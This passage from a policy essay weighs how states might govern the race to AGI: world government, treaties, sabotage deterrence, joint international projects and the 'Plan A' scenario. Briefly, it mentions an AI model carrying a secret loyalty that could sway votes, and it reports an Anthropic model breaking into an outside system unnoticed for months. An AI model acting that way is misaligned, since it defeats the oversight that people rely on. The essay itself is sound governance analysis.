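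Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts this with the "Weberian" view that only an authoritative world state is enough. The name comes from Max Weber, who defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force. A Weberian can point out that the American union broke apart in 1861 and the federal government restored it by winning a war. Mutual restraint would make tyranny less likely, but a nuclear-armed member determined to build AGI could still defy the rest.

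In their 2024 essay *Bounding Superpowers*, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this republican tradition to superintelligence. They write that such an AI "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). If they are right about its powers, constitutional checks could restrain the people who wanted to build or use it much better than they could restrain the AI itself. Judges can overrule a president because they understand what he has done and officials will obey them. They might not understand a superintelligence's decisions, and it would not need officials to carry them out, so the checks would have to work before anyone built it.

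#### A mandate limited to AI

An authority over AI alone would preserve most of the variety that a full world state threatens, and people could still move to a country with better laws.

A world government with a mandate limited to AI might still expand its power. Caplan imagines a world environmental agency that ends up running much of the economy, because almost everything people do affects the environment. AI is also spreading into banks, hospitals and armies, and an official who could switch off any data centre could threaten all of them. It would be safer to define the mandate by specific acts, such as training a model above a stated size, and let an independent court reverse any order that went beyond them. The list of acts would need regular updates as training became more efficient.

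#### Divided control

Several countries could share control of the authority's forces so that none could command them alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aspiring tyrant captures any one country's vote, and a 30% chance that any one country wrongly refuses to act against a real rogue programme. If the countries' decisions are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who must agree | Chance that a tyrant gains control | Chance of failing to stop a rogue programme |
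|---|---|---|
| One country | 10% | 30% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% |

Requiring three votes out of five countries protects better against tyranny than relying on one country, and also makes the authority more useful. Requiring all five votes makes tyranny almost impossible but the authority nearly useless. The figures behind this comparison are invented, and they rest on the doubtful assumption that the countries vote independently. If all five relied on copies of the same AI, a single secret loyalty in that AI could control all five votes. To stay independent, the countries would need AI systems from different developers, and people who could still do the work without AI.

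#### Expiry dates

The authority's powers could lapse after, say, ten years unless most members voted to renew them. The Roman Republic set a similar limit on its emergency dictators, who for about three centuries held office for no more than six months. But Sulla later took the post without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the law.

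An expiry date for an AGI authority would have the same weakness. It would work only if someone could make the authority give up power, so it would have to come before the authority had an AI army. An expiry date could also revive the race, because governments that expected the authority to end would prepare to build AGI as soon as it did. One way to reduce that problem would be to replace the leaders and review their powers often, but keep the ban on dangerous training until members voted to end it.

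### How likely would tyranny have to be?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can compare the danger of tyranny with the danger of leaving states as rivals. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that catastrophe is 20% likely under rival states and 5% likely under a world government, and that permanent tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value. For now, the calculation leaves out the chance that rival states also end in tyranny.

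The expected value under rival states is 0.80. Under a world government it is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8t), where t is the chance of tyranny if there is no catastrophe. The two are equal when t is 19.7%, so the world government is better only if tyranny is less than about 20% likely. Changing one input at a time gives these thresholds:

| Change to the example | World government is better if tyranny is less likely than |
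|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Catastrophe is 10% likely under rival states | 7% |
| Catastrophe is 50% likely under rival states | 59% |
| Catastrophe is 1% likely under a world government | 24% |
| Catastrophe is 15% likely under a world government | 7% |
| Tyranny destroys 40% of the future's value | 39% |
| Tyranny destroys all of it | 16% |

The threshold depends most on the danger under rival states, which is also the main point of disagreement. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. In the main example, a 25% chance of tyranny makes a world government slightly worse than rival states, with a value of 0.76 against 0.80. But if catastrophe were more than 24% likely under rival states, the world government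 would be better even with Caplan's 25% figure.

Caplan accepted that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He opposed world government partly because he thought people usually exaggerate such dangers, and he warned on Econlib (2008) that those who want one to prevent catastrophes "could easily be paving the way" for something worse. His 25% was a guess about political unification in general, made long before today's AI. The figure might be lower for a narrow body with divided control and higher for a government with the world's only AGI.

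A race between rival states could also end in tyranny, if one state won and dominated the rest. If the chance of that were 10% given no catastrophe, the threshold in the main example would rise from 20% to 28%, and a world government would be better even with Caplan's figure of 25%.

The risk that the transition starts a war lowers the highest chance of tyranny worth accepting. If founding the world government had a 5% chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe, that threshold would fall from 20% to 14%. If the chance of war were above 16%, the world government would not be worth founding even if it could never become a tyranny.

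An attempt that is likely to fail has to be safer still. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of producing a world government, and otherwise the states go on as before. Even with no risk of tyranny, the attempt would be worth making only if its chance of starting the war were below about 2%. Quiet diplomacy might meet that standard, but threats against a nuclear power would not.

The main example also assumes that the only alternative to a world government is rivalry without an effective agreement. If a treaty could cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, a world government would be better than the treaty only if the chance of tyranny were below about 7%.

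## Arrangements short of a world government

A world government would use force to stop a state from building unsafe AGI. An arrangement that leaves states independent has to work without that power. It can try to weaken their motive to race, but it also needs a way to deal with a state that refuses to join.

### A treaty between the leading powers

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence because they face a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The table gives their payoffs, with higher numbers being better. The last column changes only the payoff for racing alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

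| This country | Its rival | Payoff in the trust dilemma | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

A country that expects its rivals to hold back gets a payoff of 10 if it holds back too. Racing would give it 12 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 2 in the trust dilemma, where by racing it might start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its own freedom.

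These payoffs also show how much trust a treaty needs. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9 (about 11%). That is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

In another, less encouraging example from the paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would build it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. So how reliable a treaty's inspections need to be depends on how dangerous leaders think it would be to win the race.

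Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is already in use throughout the economy. AI in general has both features. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have neither, since it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on its product yet. This is harder to believe than it was in 2024, because AI companies now use models like the ones they sell to speed up their own research, and an inspector would have to distinguish between two uses of very similar systems.

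A treaty is weakest against a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because a rational state would have no reason to cheat and the fear of war would discourage states that weren't rational. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows force, but in practice hardly anyone could use it against a superpower.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, propose a more modest arrangement in UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), in which the two governments cooperate to contain cyber incidents caused by AI before they spread through other countries and shared software. This would require neither trust nor a slowdown. A government that reported its own failure might be embarrassed, but it would keep its place in the race. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it doesn't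 weaken the motive to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They propose relying instead on the threat of sabotage, which works even against a state that has signed no agreement.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They would therefore wreck the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to begin. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

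1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could try to protect its project by putting the data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

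One proposal is that governments deliberately keep their data centres vulnerable to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that neither could strike first and then block the retaliation. States would build large data centres far from cities and tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack. They would also admit inspectors, so that nobody mistakenly bombed a data centre that was only running a chatbot service. The inspector might be an AI that examined secret code and reported only whether the project broke the rules.

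If the threat were reliable, it would remove much of the motive to race, because a state would gain nothing from a project that others were sure to destroy. But the saboteurs have to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to doubt that they would:

- Chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better methods had made up for a shortage of hardware.
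- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- Many laboratories work on advanced AI, some of them at several sites, and an intelligence agency would have to watch them all.
- A spy who is monitoring a laboratory looks just like one who is stealing its research, so the monitoring could itself start a conflict.

A government could therefore miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is secretly rushing to build superintelligence, and that spies would detect a real attempt 80% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of the years without one. Only about a quarter of their warnings would be correct. A government that waited for better evidence might wait too long, and one that expected its rival to panic might strike first.

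Anthropic took seven months to discover that one of its own models had broken into an outside system, so a foreign spy agency could easily miss a similar incident. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that a single unknown flaw in a phone or workplace messaging program might let spies read most companies' secrets. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate than American ones, so China might see much more than the United States would.

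The threat of sabotage is probably a deterrent to an obvious, enormous project, but it is much less reliable against a small one, or against an intelligence explosion that begins inside a data centre everyone already knows about.

### One state leads, then sets the rules

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its democratic allies to get far enough ahead that rivals would accept their terms. The coalition would then offer a bargain modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Its members would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack others. In return, other countries would give up their own projects and accept safety rules.

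This plan is attractive because it needs no agreement from China until the end, when China would have the most reason to accept. Until then it makes the race worse, because it depends on the allies winning. Once they had won, China would have only their word that they would keep the bargain.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for anyone who tries this. If rivals can steal the project's research, the project will lose its lead. If they can't, they may attack before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals could easily find it by satellite and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

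The plan could stop an unwilling state only if the lead were decisive, and the present lead is about half a year. The United States tried to bargain from a much stronger position in 1946, when it had the world's only atomic bombs.

### The joint project of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of atomic energy that drew much of its reasoning from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. If countries ran their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to guess whether each was for power or for bombs. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own all the dangerous facilities, leaving countries free to do safer work such as medical research. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that none could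 seize enough of them to dominate the rest.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before controls began. At the end of December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

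Baruch's changes made the plan harder to accept, but Stalin would probably have refused the original too. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and foreigners running plants on Soviet soil would have opened up a very secretive country. The Soviet Union would also have had to reveal its uranium and stop its research while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more.

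Banning states from the dangerous activity itself is still a useful idea, because inspectors would not have to judge intentions. But AI raises the same problem of who gives up an advantage first.

### Joint projects today

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, gradually increase their investment, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

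The philosopher William MacAskill gives much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

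The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the project's frontier training and ban all other frontier training on their territory. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

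MacAskill proposes checks to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut any of them down. The model's weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could put the pieces together. These checks are weaker than they look, because a country can disconnect a switch on its own soil and someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

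Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a share of its equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty if they stopped training frontier models. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI products. This might satisfy a country that could never have built AGI. China can build its own models and increasingly its own chips, so losing that trade would hurt it less. It could join, but not as a founder, and the project would have an American majority. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

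The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. That rivalry did no harm, but a second AGI project would create a race. MacAskill also wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to build a lead that it could use to proceed more cautiously. He admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start would be worth it. He supports the whole plan only tentatively.

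#### Monopolising only the most dangerous work

A joint project would threaten outsiders less if it controlled less of AI development. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a monopoly only on large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, design chips or create something like an engineered pathogen. Companies everywhere could keep building AI for medicine, forecasting or education, and governments could subsidise the kinds that help people make better decisions.

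This weakens the motive to race more than a general ban would, because a country outside the project would still get most of the economic benefit. MacAskill thinks the arrangement would be enforceable, since only a handful of companies can afford such large runs and inspectors could work inside them. But it is hard to separate AI that writes software from AI that does AI research. Many companies' best-selling product is a coding agent that their own researchers also use. MacAskill acknowledges that someone could also train a permitted model further until it was good at forbidden work.

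#### A one-month convention

MacAskill has also proposed a way to postpone the hardest negotiations until governments take them seriously. In Forethought's plan for a global convention, a panel of experts would use AI tests and economic data to judge when an intelligence explosion was beginning, and would then announce it. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month after the announcement. Any country that also paused, and let others verify that it had, could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space, and on protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

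The United States could pause for a month without losing its lead, which is longer than that. The pause might also reduce the danger of theft or attack by rivals who would otherwise fear being left behind. But a month is very short. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had already written most of the text. MacAskill hopes that a planned convention would encourage similar preparation, and that delegates could extend the pause if needed.

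Choosing when to call the convention could be harder than he suggests. Some experts would call the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic the start of an intelligence explosion, while others would want more evidence. A convention would also do nothing to stop a country that stayed away unless the delegates agreed to act against it.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a bargain with China is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario's "Plan A" as an attempt to delay superintelligence until the world is ready, because the researchers do not think people can prevent it.

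Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would still train the models, but under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development once AI was about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems would then work on alignment inside secure data centres, watched by people and by AI from other companies and countries.

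Plan A is meant to weaken the motive to race by requiring laboratories to publish how they train their models, so that nobody could keep a large lead for long. China might accept because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States might accept because it could no longer control events at home while it feared being overtaken.

Plan A also has to deal with cheating and collapse. Its designers expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million chips would stay hidden. That is about 5%, more than three times the share that Plan A assumes. If one government controlled all of them, its secret project might need far less than ten years.

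If the deal broke down, both countries would have many more chips than when they signed it, and the new race would be faster than the old one. The deal would therefore let each country destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the example of putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy them without bombing the other's territory.

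#### Would either country sign?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse, because they would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. A deal that kept the United States well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection is strong as long as American leaders think they are winning, but it would be weaker if they came to fear their own AI more than China's.

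Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China would feel it needed the agreement. China is only months behind in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

The same critique points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, and American regulators think this is too dangerous. The two presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. A government might hesitate to give its rival the power to destroy much of its economy without knowing how the two would settle such arguments. It might also worry that the rival would use this power for some other purpose. If the American economy depended more on AI than the Chinese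 one, for example, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. Experts would also probably disagree about whether a forbidden AI was close, whereas radar can detect a nuclear launch.

The author replied that even this loose arrangement would be safer than the present situation. That seems right, but it does not make either government more likely to sign. Without agreed procedures, the plan relies on both countries having sensible leaders in every crisis for over a decade.

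The plan also threatens privacy, because inspectors would need equipment that could let governments read almost everything people asked an AI to do. The author replied that the plan could work while allowing many more private uses of AI than the scenario does.

80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now believes the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Because Chinese companies depend partly on copying American advances, regulating American companies would slow them too.

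Most countries could refuse to join Plan A without defeating it, since few could get enough chips to matter. If China or the United States refused, the plan's only fallback would be to keep racing.

### Giving many states an off switch

Plan A has no global regulator. A more centralised design would put most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote sites under an international body. To stop dangerous work, the body could limit or cut off a country's access to advanced AI, and a minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could shut down any site remotely, including one run by the body itself. As a last resort, a powerful state could bomb a site.

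This addresses a weakness of the UN Security Council, where one great power can protect itself with a veto. It also lets states defend themselves against the central body if a tyrant captures it. A low threshold makes the switch easier to use, whether rightly or wrongly. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 60% chance of voting to stop a truly dangerous project and a 10% chance of voting to stop a safe one. If the members decide independently, the results are as follows.

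| Votes needed to shut a site down | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of ten | 99% | 7% |
| Six of ten | 63% | 0.01% |

The lower threshold looks better if a wrongful shutdown delays research by only a few weeks, but worse once hospitals and power grids depend on the same chips. A state could also refuse to put its chips in the shared sites. Other states would then have to find those chips and risk a war to disable them, as they would under any other plan.

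### Sharing safety methods

States could make a race less dangerous without agreeing to stop it by sharing ways to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. The United States gained from this because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

Such an offer can fail. After the September 11 attacks, the United States considered giving Pakistan the same kind of lock. American lawyers worried that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officials feared that the locks would contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons. The United States helped Pakistan with other security measures instead.

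China might be just as suspicious of American safety software. It would have less to fear from a published method that its own engineers could check and rebuild. But the American government would worry that the method might also improve China's AI. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it safer, and the same approach later helped make ChatGPT a success.

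Sharing methods for controlling AI does not remove the motive to race. It could even encourage a cautious state to go ahead, as happens in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe when rivals are not very hostile. But sharing could help even with a state that refuses to join any arrangement, because that state would still want to control its own AI. The less a method slows development, the more likely such a state is to use it.

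### What governments have agreed to

By December 2026 no government had accepted a binding international limit on how powerful an AI it could build. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

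The shared warnings could be useful if companies gave them promptly. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, it waited five days to learn from OpenAI whose models were responsible. But each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, and the two governments that matter most in a race between states have promised nothing.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request is not binding, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, but it can only assess risks, not tell governments what to do about them.

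In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate national rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. It might give Chinese and foreign officials a regular place to meet. But Li did not propose that it inspect data centres or limit training, and the United States would be reluctant to give those powers to an organisation based in China.

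The UN Security Council could in principle order every country to accept inspections, since its decisions bind all UN members. The United States and China can each veto such an order, as the Soviet Union could in 1946.
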